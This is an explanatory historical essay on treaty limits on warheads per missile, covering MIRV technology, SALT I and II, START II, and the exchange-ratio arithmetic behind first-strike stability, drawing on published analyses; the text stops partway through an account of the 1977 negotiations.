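# Treaty limits on warheads per missile, from the SALT II freeze to the START II ban on multiple-warhead ICBMs

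## Missiles with several warheads and the treaties that dealt with them

In the late 1960s the United States learned to put several nuclear warheads on one long-range missile and aim each at a different target. The Soviet Union followed a few years later. Strategists disliked these missiles mainly because a country that fired first could hope to destroy several enemy missiles with each one it launched. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979, froze each type of missile at the number of warheads it had already carried in tests. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Neither treaty entered into force, although both countries largely kept to SALT II for some years.

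### How one missile reaches several targets

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres, launched from an underground silo or a vehicle. According to the text of SALT II, reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, this threshold is the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) serves the same purpose but is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull.

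A ballistic missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes of flight. The payload then coasts through space like a thrown stone, on a path set by its speed and direction when the engines shut down. Each warhead descends through the atmosphere inside a reentry vehicle (RV), a casing that shields it from the heat. One RV holds one warhead, and the treaties count RVs, so writers on arms control use "RV" and "warhead" almost interchangeably.

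On a missile with a single reentry vehicle (RV), the main engines do nearly all the aiming. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) needs one more stage on top, a small manoeuvring platform called the bus, which has its own guidance computer and small rocket motors. Once the main engines have dropped away, the bus adjusts its speed and direction until its path leads to the first target, then releases one RV, which continues along that path without power. The bus fires its motors again to shift to a slightly different path that ends at the second target, releases another RV, and repeats the process until it is empty. A small change of speed at this stage moves the point of impact a long way, so a modest supply of fuel is enough. The fuel still limits how far apart one missile's targets can be, usually to a few hundred kilometres, or up to about 1,500 for some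 designs.

Dividing the payload in this way (fractionation) reduces its total explosive power. The American Minuteman III, the first missile with MIRVs to enter service, carried three warheads of about 170 kilotons each. Its predecessor carried a single warhead of 1.2 megatons, more than twice the combined yield of those three. Better accuracy made up for the smaller explosions, since a warhead that lands closer to a silo needs much less power to destroy it.

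Some older missiles also carried several RVs but could attack only one target each. The American Polaris A-3, a submarine missile of 1964, carried three that fell in a cluster around a single aiming point, as did some Soviet SS-11 ICBMs. Such a cluster therefore counts as one warhead in many tallies.

Three Soviet ICBMs matter most in this history. Western writers use their NATO names, the SS-17, SS-19 and SS-18, while Soviet negotiators called them the RS-16, RS-18 and RS-20, respectively. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used a Soviet official's papers to reconstruct what they carried. The SS-17 had four warheads and the SS-19 had six. The SS-18, by far the largest, had eight in its main early version and ten in the next.

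### Why the first agreement left MIRVs alone

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The five-year Interim Agreement, commonly called SALT I, froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. The United States could keep 1,054 for ICBMs and 656 for SLBMs. The Soviet Union, which was still building, was allowed just over 1,600 for ICBMs and 740 for SLBMs. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

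Timing is part of the explanation. The United States first flight-tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. A few days later Soviet-led forces occupied Czechoslovakia, and the summit that was to open the talks was cancelled. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, argues in his encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* that the lost year did lasting damage. By the time the negotiators met, the United States had a deployable MIRV, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

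Finished tests mattered so much because each side could observe the other's test flights with radars and satellites, but could not tell whether a missile in its silo carried one RV or three. A ban on testing would therefore have been fairly easy to check, provided it came before either side had tested enough to trust the weapon. After that, a ban would have required inspectors to examine the missiles themselves, which the Soviet government refused to allow.

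Some powerful American officials also opposed a ban. Kieninger (2016) traces the dispute through American archives in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, proposed in 1969 that both countries stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. Smith warned that if negotiators leave a weapon out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw MIRVs as a technical lead worth keeping, and Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed it.

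Congress, however, wanted a ban, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to reject. The American draft prohibited testing and deployment, permitted production, and required on-site inspection. The Soviet reply prohibited production and deployment, permitted testing, and included no inspection. Each side proposed to permit the step it still needed, since the Americans had nearly finished testing and wanted to build, while the Soviets had yet to test.

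Kieninger calls the result a mistake, and the growth of the Soviet force in the following years gives that view some support. But it depends on whether the Soviet leaders would have accepted Smith's plan, a bargain nobody tried, and Kieninger concedes that we can't know. It is clearer that the official case for MIRVs had weakened by 1972. Their main justification had been that they could overwhelm a Soviet missile defence, and the ABM Treaty now kept such defences very small.

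### More warheads on much the same missiles

Robert Norris and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, compiled year-by-year figures for both forces in *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1990). The table gives their figures for the end of 1970 and 1980.

| | Launchers, 1970 | Warheads, 1970 | Launchers, 1980 | Warheads, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
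| US ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,244 | 1,054 | 2,144 |
| US SLBMs | 656 | 656 | 592 | 4,896 |
| Soviet ICBMs | 1,361 | 1,361 | 1,398 | 5,002 |
| Soviet SLBMs | 317 | 287 | 990 | 1,910 |

The number of American missile silos did not change, but the three-warhead Minuteman III was in 550 of them by July 1975. The larger increase in warheads came at sea. According to Norris and Cochran's 1997 revision of the figures, the first submarine with Poseidon missiles went on patrol on 31 March 1971, and each Poseidon carried ten warheads. On land and at sea combined, American missile warheads rose from 1,900 to 7,040 over the decade while launchers fell from 1,710 to 1,646, so the average per launcher rose from about one warhead to more than four.

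The Soviet Union deployed its first missile with MIRVs in 1974. From 1970 to 1980, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers grew by less than 3 percent, while the number of ICBM warheads grew by a factor of more than three and a half. The number of submarine launch tubes, however, tripled. SALT I allowed some of this increase, because a country could add submarine launchers if it dismantled an equal number of older launchers. Even so, about 70 percent of the missile warheads the Soviet Union added during the decade went onto ICBMs.

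These figures are estimates, and the Soviet ones are especially uncertain. Norris and Cochran generally assumed that each Soviet missile carried its full load of warheads, though they thought it unlikely that all of them did. They also counted each cluster of warheads on the Polaris and SS-11 missiles as one warhead. The US Defense Department published lower totals, which included bomber weapons, of 4,000 American and 1,800 Soviet at the end of 1970 and 9,000 and 7,000 at the end of 1980. Norris and Cochran's totals, also including bomber weapons, are 5,239 and 2,216 for 1970 and 10,608 and 7,480 for 1980. The totals differ, but both sets show the two forces growing over the decade.

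In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement did, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. He was right about the total, since the United States still had nearly twice as many missile warheads at the end of 1977, when the agreement's five years had ended. But that year the Soviet Union moved ahead in ICBM warheads, by 2,363 to 2,144, and its land-based force was the one that worried American planners. Podvig cites some intelligence projections from the time that this force would have 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Norris and Cochran give a figure of 6,420 for 1985.

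All this made the number of launchers a poor measure of nuclear strength. According to a declassified American study held by the National Security Archive, counting delivery vehicles had worked well enough while one side was far ahead in everything, but became less useful once accuracy, payload and multiple warheads had to be considered.

### Limiting a number and limiting a property

SALT I was a numerical limit. It fixed how many launchers each side could have but, with minor exceptions, did not restrict what their missiles could do. A qualitative limit restricts what a weapon can do or how it is built, regardless of quantity. Examples include a cap on the number of RVs per missile, called a fractionation limit, and a ban on testing new types of missile.

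A limit on total warheads does not fully replace a limit on warheads per missile, because it does not control how the warheads are distributed. Under a ceiling of 1,200 warheads, a country could deploy 1,200 missiles with one warhead each or 120 missiles with ten. The two forces may have much the same destructive power, but an enemy who destroys one silo in the second force destroys ten warheads.

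The first article of SALT II committed the parties to limit their arms "quantitatively and qualitatively". The summary by the Federation of American Scientists lists the ceilings on launchers separately from the restrictions on missile design and testing, but some of the ceilings combine the two kinds of limit. One of them allowed each side 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with MIRVs. This ceiling limited the number of launchers only for missiles of a certain design, and by itself it would have allowed either side to increase the warheads on a missile from three to ten.

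Rules for artificial intelligence involve a similar choice. A government can cap the computing power used to build a system (a scale cap) or what the finished system can do (a capability cap).

### The treaties and their legal status

An arms treaty between two countries enters into force after both sign it, ratify it and exchange the ratification documents. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Several of the agreements that followed SALT I did not complete this process.

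- SALT II: Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 18 June 1979. Neither country ratified it, though both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.
- START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty: George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It was in force from December 1994 to December 2009.
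- START II: Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed it in January 1993. It never entered into force.
- SORT, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty or Moscow Treaty: George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed it in May 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2019) gives its upper limit as 2,200 operationally deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. It entered into force in 2003, and New START replaced it in 2011.
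- New START: Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, and was in force from 5 February 2011 until it expired on 5 February 2026.

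## Why warheads per missile affect the incentive to strike first

SALT II and START II limited warheads per missile because of a theory about how a nuclear war might begin. A missile in a silo can't move, so an enemy who knows where the silo is can aim at it. If the enemy uses two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten, it eliminates eight more warheads than it uses, but if the missile carries only one, the enemy uses more than it eliminates. Strategists argued that silo missiles with many warheads would therefore tempt leaders on both sides to fire first in a severe crisis.

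The arithmetic is simple. People disagreed mostly about the numbers that go into it, and about whether any government would act on the result.

### The chance of destroying a silo

The calculation starts with two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is how close to the silo a warhead must explode to destroy it. It is larger for more powerful explosions and smaller for stronger silos. The circular error probable (CEP), a measure of accuracy, is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads aimed at it are expected to land.

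The model assumes that misses follow a bell curve, so they thin out quickly with distance. Half of the warheads land more than one CEP from the target, but only one in sixteen lands more than two CEPs away. The share that lands outside the lethal radius is 0.5 raised to the power (LR/CEP)². The rest destroy the silo, so the chance that one warhead succeeds is:

p = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

*Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives this formula for weapons in general. The physicist Hobson applied it to silos in *The ICBM Basing Question* (1991). The formula assumes that an explosion destroys the target if it falls within the lethal radius and does no damage otherwise. This simplifies reality, but Hobson reports general agreement that the error is small compared with the uncertainty about the inputs.

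In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) considered a Soviet SS-19 attack on an American Minuteman silo. One of the missile's half-megaton warheads could destroy the silo from about 300 metres, and its estimated CEP was 250 metres. LR/CEP is therefore 1.2, its square is 1.44, and p is 63 percent.

The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving the CEP helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), a paper for the US Senate, gives a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 1,200 feet less than a 50 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman-type silo. With a CEP of 600 feet, the chance rises to almost 90 percent. An equally accurate warhead with the yield of the Hiroshima bomb has less than a 20 percent chance.

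An attacker can also aim several warheads at the same silo. The silo survives only if all of them fail, so the chance that n warheads destroy it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Two SS-19 warheads would destroy a silo 86 percent of the time if every missile worked. Bunn and Tsipis thought 75 percent a more plausible reliability for Soviet missiles. Multiplying p by 0.75 before applying the second formula lowers P to 72 percent, close to the estimate the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were quoting at the time. The formula also assumes that the warheads fail independently, so a careful attacker would take the two from different missiles. If both came from the same missile, its failure would leave the silo intact.

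### Warheads destroyed for each warhead spent

Suppose every missile carries m warheads and the attacker aims n warheads at each silo. On average each silo attacked costs the attacker n warheads and costs the victim m·P. Dividing the second by the first gives the exchange ratio:

exchange ratio = m·P/n

In a hypothetical example, two countries have 100 silo missiles each. The attacker aims two warheads at each silo it targets. Each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the missile inside (p), so the two together have a 0.96 chance (P). If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker's whole force can cover only 50 silos. It destroys 48 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 52. The exchange ratio, or missiles destroyed per missile used, is 0.48.

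If every missile instead carries five warheads, the attacker can cover all 100 silos with 40 missiles and destroy 96 of the silos. It then has 60 missiles with 300 warheads left, while the victim has four missiles with 20. The exchange ratio is 2.4. The break-even point, where the attacker destroys as many warheads as it uses, is n/P, or just above two warheads per missile.

The attacker could instead aim one warhead at each silo. This uses half as many warheads but leaves a fifth of the silos intact instead of a twenty-fifth. The table lists the exchange ratio for both kinds of attack, with p still at 0.8.

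| Warheads per missile | One warhead per silo | Two warheads per silo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 8.00 | 4.80 |

When the two sides' missiles differ, as they do in practice, the number of warheads on the target missile determines the exchange ratio. The number on the attacker's missiles determines how many it has to launch and how many it can keep in reserve. Putting ten warheads on each silo missile therefore makes it both a more effective weapon and a more attractive target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* lists both effects, and adds that an attacker who used two warheads on every silo would still destroy more warheads than it used.

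Hobson made the same comparison with estimates of real forces in the mid-1990s. He inverted the exchange ratio to get the "price to attack", the number of warheads an attacker uses for each one it destroys. For American missiles in silos, the figure was 2.1 with one warhead per missile, 0.7 with three and 0.2 with ten. For Soviet missiles it was 2.4 with one warhead, 0.4 with six and 0.25 with ten, although he assumed that Soviet silos were twice as strong. He suggested treating any value below 1 as destabilising.

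When each missile carried only one warhead, an attack on an opponent's silos would have used up more missiles than it destroyed. The Congressional Budget Office described such an attack as "a self-disarming act", because some of the attacker's missiles would inevitably fail or miss. It called the arrival of MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, the crucial event that changed this.

### Temptation and fear in a crisis

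First-strike stability means that neither side expects to do better by attacking first than by waiting, even when war seems close. The Congressional Budget Office called this crisis stability and distinguished it from the risk that a country with vulnerable missiles would respond by building more.

An exchange ratio that favors the attacker undermines stability because it gives each country two reasons to strike first. The first is the advantage it could gain, since the attacker in the five-warhead example ends with fifteen times as many warheads as the victim. The second is the fear that if it waits, the other country will attack and destroy 96 of its 100 missiles. Writers on strategy call this pressure "use them or lose them". It can affect even a government that has no wish to attack, because that government may suspect that its opponent is about to fire out of the same fear. With one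 warhead per missile, the pressure mostly disappears, because a country that waits and is attacked still has 52 missiles, while the attacker has none left.

The theory concerns leaders who already believe that war is coming and are choosing between striking first and striking second. No serious analyst thought that a favourable ratio would lead a government to start a nuclear war outside a crisis. The Congressional Budget Office found it difficult to imagine circumstances in which starting one would be "the least miserable option".

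The same paper applied this reasoning to the MX, a planned American ICBM with ten accurate warheads. It estimated that 300 MXs could destroy about 92 percent of Soviet ICBMs in a first strike, compared with about 43 percent for the existing 550 Minuteman IIIs. If the United States put the MX in ordinary silos, Soviet leaders would have a strong reason in a crisis to destroy it before it could fire. *Forgoing SALT* (Dombey, 1986), a later paper from the same office, used the number of warheads on fixed ICBMs that could destroy hardened targets to compare how stable the two forces would be in a crisis.

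### Submarines and mobile missiles

This reasoning applies only if the attacker knows where the missiles are. A submarine at sea may carry nearly 200 warheads, far more than any silo, but an enemy who can't find it can't target it. The number of warheads on each of its missiles therefore makes no difference to the exchange, and START II later exempted submarine missiles from its ban. In port, however, the same submarine is an extremely good target. The Congressional Budget Office reported that about 55 percent of American missile submarines were at sea in peacetime, compared with 11 percent of Soviet ones.

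Missiles on trains or trucks depend on concealment in the same way. Hobson considered 500 American warheads on trains scattered at random over 160,000 kilometres of railway. An attacker would have to bombard long stretches of track and would use about 40 warheads for each one destroyed, however many each missile carried. If the attacker learned to find individual trains, it would need only about 0.1 warheads for each one destroyed, because each train would carry 20. If the trains were parked at known bases and the attack came with little warning, it would need only 0.04. Mobility doesn't help much unless the missiles are already dispersed, and a mobile missile with many warheads gives the enemy a strong reason to invest in finding it.

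### How sure an attacker could be

Critics of the theory, including Bunn and Tsipis, pointed out that nobody had ever tried such an attack and that the neat percentages relied on a lot of guesswork. A new American ICBM typically had 25 to 30 test flights early in its deployment, then five to ten a year. The Soviet Union flew most of its tests over a range of 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000. The earth's gravity varies from place to place, so a missile that was accurate on the test range could be less accurate over the Arctic. No country had ever exposed a silo to a real nuclear explosion.

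Worsening one input at a time lowered the 72 percent estimate for two warheads per silo. The estimate fell to 66 percent if the CEP was 10 percent larger than expected, to 67 percent if reliability was 10 percent lower, and to 68 percent if silos were 20 percent stronger.

Warheads could also disable one another, which planners called fratricide. The first explosion over a silo throws up dust and debris, and a reentry vehicle arriving at about six kilometres per second could break up if it hit a particle weighing a few grams. Even mild fratricide lowered the estimated share of silos destroyed to 65 percent. With every input unfavourable to the attacker, the share fell to 45 percent. A systematic error would lower it further by pushing all the warheads in the same direction. If they landed on average about 280 metres off target, the share fell to 31 percent.

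Fratricide also limits how much an attacker can gain by using more warheads. The Congressional Budget Office thought fratricide would probably hold an attacker to one or two explosions per silo. Most of the 6,000 to 7,000 warheads the office expected on Soviet ICBMs would therefore have been useless in a single attack on the 1,054 American silos.

These strong objections weaken the claim that the Minuteman force was an attractive target. Bunn and Tsipis counted 2,100 warheads in its 1,000 silos. A Soviet attack with two warheads per silo would have used 2,000 warheads. It would have destroyed about 1,500 at their central estimate, about 950 in their bad case, and only about 1,800 even if every Soviet missile had worked. The exchange ratio would therefore have been unfavorable to the Soviet Union in all three cases. They also found that adding a third wave in the bad case would use 1,000 more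 Soviet warheads and destroy only 250 more American ones.

But a lower P raises the break-even point without removing it. If two warheads fired at a silo have a 45 percent chance of destroying it, the break-even point is 4.4 warheads per missile instead of about two, and the MX carried ten. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if the United States put 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos, 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 770 American ones even with unfavourable conditions and fratricide, though half of the 200 would have to be large single warheads with improved guidance. The technical doubts are therefore a good reason not to be alarmed by missiles with two or three warheads, but they are a weak argument against limiting missiles with ten.

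The doubts were also likely to shrink as missiles became more accurate. Bunn and Tsipis expected accuracy to keep doubling about every seven years, and found that an SS-19 with twice the accuracy would destroy more than 80 percent of the Minuteman silos even with some bad luck. Kill probability also depended heavily on the missile. Mehuron's *Characteristics for Nuclear Weapon Systems, Circa 2006* reproduces a table from a 1991 Congressional Budget Office study that gives a single-warhead kill probability of 0.26 for the older Minuteman III warhead and 0.76 for the MX.

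### The weapons that would survive

A country that lost all its silos would still have submarines and bombers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a surprise Soviet attack in the mid-1980s would leave the United States with about 6,400 warheads. If American forces were already on alert, which seemed more likely in a crisis, about 10,100 would survive. A thousand submarine warheads could destroy roughly three quarters of Soviet industrial targets. A Soviet leader seems to have had little to gain from destroying more ICBM warheads than the attack used if the reply destroyed most Soviet cities.

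The American government argued about this internally. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Defense Department's official history, analysts on the National Security Council staff held in 1972 that submarines would keep the balance stable even if Soviet missiles became able to destroy every Minuteman. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered such an attack "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the Soviet missiles of the time.

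The Pentagon's civilian leaders disagreed. Submarine missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy silos. If the Minutemen were gone, the president could attack Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would still have missiles to destroy American cities in return. The president might therefore decide not to retaliate, and Soviet leaders might rely on that.

This reply holds only if many things go right for the attacker. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that more than 2,000 nuclear explosions close to the ground would cause between 20 and 40 million civilian casualties, and they could not believe that the United States would fail to respond. The United States could also use its surviving weapons against bases and armies instead of cities. The theory looks weak as an account of how the Soviet Union might win a nuclear war.

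The argument is more convincing as an account of how frightened leaders, especially Soviet ones, might behave. Hobson estimated that the Soviet Union had 60 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, compared with 20 percent for the United States, and that, on assumptions unfavourable to the defender, an attack on each side's ICBMs would destroy about 5,000 Soviet warheads or 2,000 American ones. The Soviet Union also kept few submarines at sea, so Moscow had more reason than Washington to worry about its silos. American debate nevertheless concentrated on the threat to American silos.

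American bombers and missile silos also protected each other to some extent. Soviet submarine missiles could reach bomber bases quickly but could not destroy silos, and the ICBMs that could destroy silos took about 30 minutes to arrive. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, it would hit the bombers at least 15 minutes before the silos, and the United States could fire its ICBMs in between. Accurate submarine missiles threatened to end this protection. Hobson calculated that five American submarines with the new Trident II missile could attack every Soviet silo twice at the force levels then expected, and that submarine missiles could destroy silos and bombers at the same time.

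### Emptying the silos before they are hit

The victim of an attack could also fire its missiles while the enemy's were still in the air, a policy known as launch on warning. The attacker would then destroy empty silos, and the exchange ratio would drop to zero. Bunn and Tsipis wrote in 1983 that the United States had renounced launch on warning because a mistake would be catastrophic. Dombey wrote in 1986 that American policy neither assumed such a launch nor ruled it out. Either way, a Soviet planner could not have relied on the missiles still being in their silos.

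Fratricide would help the defender. An attacker sending two waves must wait several minutes between them for the debris to settle. A missile rising slowly out of its silo can pass through dust that would destroy an incoming warhead, so if a quarter of the first wave failed, at least a quarter of the defender's missiles might escape before the second arrived. The attacker could try to prevent this by exploding warheads over the silos at intervals, but that would use more warheads.

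A government that relies on launch on warning has a few minutes to decide, from radar and satellite data, whether to fire its missiles. If the warning is false, firing them starts a nuclear war. Missiles with many warheads make this danger worse because their owner would lose more warheads by waiting if the attack were real. Launch on warning makes a deliberate attack less attractive but an accidental war more likely, so it is a poor reason to worry less about vulnerable silos.

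Podvig describes a less dangerous version in *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021). In the early 1980s the Soviet Union adopted what he calls launch from under attack. An early-warning alarm could trigger a preliminary command, but the order to launch would follow only after sensors detected nuclear explosions. An attacker cannot hit every silo at once, so many missiles would have a few minutes to launch after the first explosions elsewhere. A false radar signal alone could not start a war. But the system requires commanders, cables and missiles to keep working under nuclear attack, and Podvig admits that the number of missiles that would get away is unknowable.

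### Whether to limit warheads per missile or something else

In the 100-missile example, moving from one warhead per missile to five also multiplies the total number of warheads by five, so the larger total could explain the result. Holding the total at 500 a side rules out that explanation. If each side has 500 single-warhead missiles, an attacker that uses all of them at two warheads per silo destroys 240 warheads and leaves the victim with 260. If each side has 100 five-warhead missiles, the attacker uses 200 warheads to destroy 480 and leaves the victim with 20.

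Hobson's comparison of two possible forces under START supports the same conclusion. Each side had 4,900 missile warheads in both cases. American silos held an average of 3.6 warheads each in the first case and 1.9 in the second, with some of the difference moved to submarines. The number of warheads needed to attack each American silo-based warhead rose from 0.6 to 1.1, and similar changes on the Soviet side raised the figure there from 0.3 to 0.7. More recent modelling described on the defence website War on the Rocks uses a measure called counterforce efficiency, which is the number of warheads at each target divided by the number of attacking warheads needed to destroy it. This is essentially the exchange ratio. If two equal forces face each other and one uses all its warheads against the other's weapons, it gives the fraction that the victim loses.

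The total number of warheads still matters when the forces are unequal. A country with 300 single-warhead missiles could fire 200 of them to destroy 96 of an opponent's 100, and would have 100 left against four. The exchange ratio would be only 0.48, yet the weaker side would be nearly disarmed. A limit on warheads per missile therefore works properly only with a ceiling on the overall force. Reischauer (1991), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, outlined such a combination for the Senate. Each country could have 1,000 strategic warheads on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, with one warhead per missile. Under this plan, about 600 American warheads could be expected to survive a Soviet first strike.

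Another option was to limit accuracy. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, told Kissinger over breakfast in August 1974 that "MIRV's are a lot of crap" unless the missiles also had accuracy and throw-weight (roughly, the weight of payload they can carry). He gave the example of the Poseidon submarine missile, which had MIRVs but could not destroy a silo. His point is consistent with the formulas, because when p is close to zero, P is too, and multiplying by ten warheads achieves little. Schlesinger's department argued that the threat to Minuteman could not be resolved without limits on Soviet accuracy.

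Limiting missiles to one warhead does, however, keep the exchange ratio from ever rising above 1, no matter how accurate missiles become, because P can never exceed 1 and an attacker must use at least one warhead per silo. The ratio can still get close to 1. Hobson warned that a single wave of very reliable warheads might destroy 90 percent of single-warhead missiles, using just over one warhead for each missile destroyed. He therefore regarded single warheads in ordinary silos as a good interim step and wanted better-protected missiles in the longer run.

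### The case for several warheads

Podvig's main objection is to the usual theory's assumption that both sides built their missiles to destroy each other's. He finds "precisely zero evidence" that the Soviet Union ever contemplated attacking American silos. By his account, Soviet officials fought over strategy in the late 1960s in what participants called a "small civil war". Military leaders wanted many cheap missiles in weak silos, with the option of firing first. Their opponents wanted stronger silos and a force that could retaliate after an attack. A commission under the scientist Mstislav Keldysh sided with those who favoured retaliation, and the Defence Council confirmed the choice in July 1969.

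Podvig argues that multiple warheads suit a strategy of retaliation. If only a handful of 200 heavy missiles survive an attack, ten warheads on each are better than one. A country that plans this way already expects to lose most of its missiles, so it feels no pressure to use them early. He also estimates that through the 1970s Soviet missiles could have destroyed no more than about 20 percent of the Minuteman silos.

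This is valuable evidence about Soviet intentions, but American leaders could not see those intentions at the time. They saw large missiles with many warheads and steadily improving accuracy. The Congressional Budget Office warned that Moscow would likewise judge American missiles by their capabilities. Podvig himself thinks the United States did plan to destroy Soviet missiles to limit the damage to itself, so by his own account the theory fitted one of the two sides. *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, favours returning several warheads to each Minuteman III, partly to limit damage in a war and partly as insurance against enemy missile defences. It argues against the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear policy review, which favoured single warheads as a way of "reducing the incentives for either side to strike first".

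Podvig and the theory's defenders also hold different things constant. Suppose a country has 100 silos and can't build more. If four missiles survive an attack, it has 20 warheads left if each missile carries five, but only four if each carries one, so adding warheads helps it retaliate. If the country is limited to 500 warheads, it does far better to spread them over 500 silos than over 100. The Soviet Union in the 1970s was in the first situation. SALT I had frozen the number of its silos, hardening them was expensive, and no agreement limited the warheads inside.

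## SALT II: each missile type frozen at the number of warheads already tested

SALT II was the first treaty to limit how many warheads a missile could carry. It capped each existing type of ICBM at the largest number of reentry vehicles that type had carried in any flight test by 1 May 1979. The cap applied until the treaty expired at the end of 1985 and did not reverse the growth of the 1970s.

By the cut-off date the Soviet Union had tested its largest missile, the SS-18, with ten warheads. American officials thought it could carry at least twice as many, and defenders of the treaty stressed that it prevented this growth. Critics pointed out that ten warheads on each SS-18 were already enough to aim nearly three at every American silo.

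### The limits in Article IV

Four paragraphs of Article IV set the limits. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the article.

- Paragraph 10 covered existing ICBMs. Neither country could flight-test or deploy a type with more RVs than that type had carried in tests by 1 May 1979.
- Paragraph 11 covered the one new type of light ICBM that each country could introduce. It could carry up to ten RVs, the most that either country had tested on any ICBM.
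- Paragraph 12 covered SLBMs. They could carry up to 14, again the most that either country had tested.
- Paragraph 13 covered long-range ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, which could carry up to ten.

Only paragraph 10 froze the number of RVs on each missile type. Paragraph 12 gave all submarine missiles the same ceiling, so a type that had flown with seven RVs could later have carried 14. A supplementary statement limited the new ICBM to the largest number of RVs it had carried by its twenty-fifth launch, or by its last launch before deployment if that came sooner.

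The limits applied to tests as well as to deployed missiles because each side could observe the other's tests. A government would hesitate to rely in a war on a missile it had never flown with 20 RVs. Other rules barred each side from getting around the freeze by fitting lighter RVs or by rehearsing the release of extra RVs without dropping anything.

The two governments also wrote their test records into the treaty documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) lists them beneath paragraph 10, with the Soviet designations in brackets.

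| Missile | Country | Launched from | Most RVs tested by 1 May 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | Silo | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States | Submarine | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | Submarine | 7 |
| SS-17 (RS-16) | Soviet Union | Silo | 4 |
| SS-19 (RS-18) | Soviet Union | Silo | 6 |
| SS-18 (RS-20) | Soviet Union | Silo | 10 |
| SS-N-18 (RSM-50) | Soviet Union | Submarine | 7 |

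Article V added three nested ceilings. Each country could have at most 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles combined. No more than 1,200 of these could be missile launchers, and no more than 820 of those launchers could be for ICBMs. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty misprints the 1,320 figure as 1,320,455.

The treaty also banned new silos and the conversion of light ICBM silos into heavy ones. A heavy ICBM was one larger than the largest light ICBM of 1979, which in practice meant the SS-18. These rules held the Soviet Union to 308 SS-18s. Its MIRVed ICBMs, limited to 820 launchers and ten RVs per missile, could carry no more than 8,200 warheads while the treaty lasted.

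### The Minuteman III promise

The table lists the Minuteman III with seven RVs, although it had never carried more than three in service. Under paragraph 10 alone, the United States could have put seven on each of its 550 Minuteman IIIs, raising their total from 1,650 warheads to 3,850. The Soviet Union could not have added warheads to its ICBMs in this way, because it already deployed each type with as many RVs as it had tested.

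In a common understanding that Carter and Brezhnev signed along with the treaty, the United States stated that it had deployed the Minuteman III with no more than three reentry vehicles (RVs) and would not test or deploy it with more during the treaty's term. The United States made no similar promise for the Poseidon, which carried ten RVs in service and had flown with 14 in tests.

A freeze based on past tests favours whichever country has tested the most warheads on a missile, even if it never meant to deploy that design. A government that expects such a freeze therefore has a reason to rush a test before the cut-off date. The promise corrected this for one missile, but it was harder to check than the limits on Soviet ICBMs. The Soviet Union would have needed new tests to add RVs to a missile, and American radars could observe those tests, whereas the United States had already done at least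 some of the testing it would need to add RVs to its own.

### The bargaining of 1978

Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website, the outline set equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers and 1,320 MIRVed systems, but no cap on RVs per missile.

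The Carter administration first sought deeper cuts. According to a Soviet record of 21 March (Wilson Center, 1977), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance suggested cutting the heaviest Soviet missiles from 300 to about 150 and freezing the creation of new ICBM types. The Soviet government rejected the plan.

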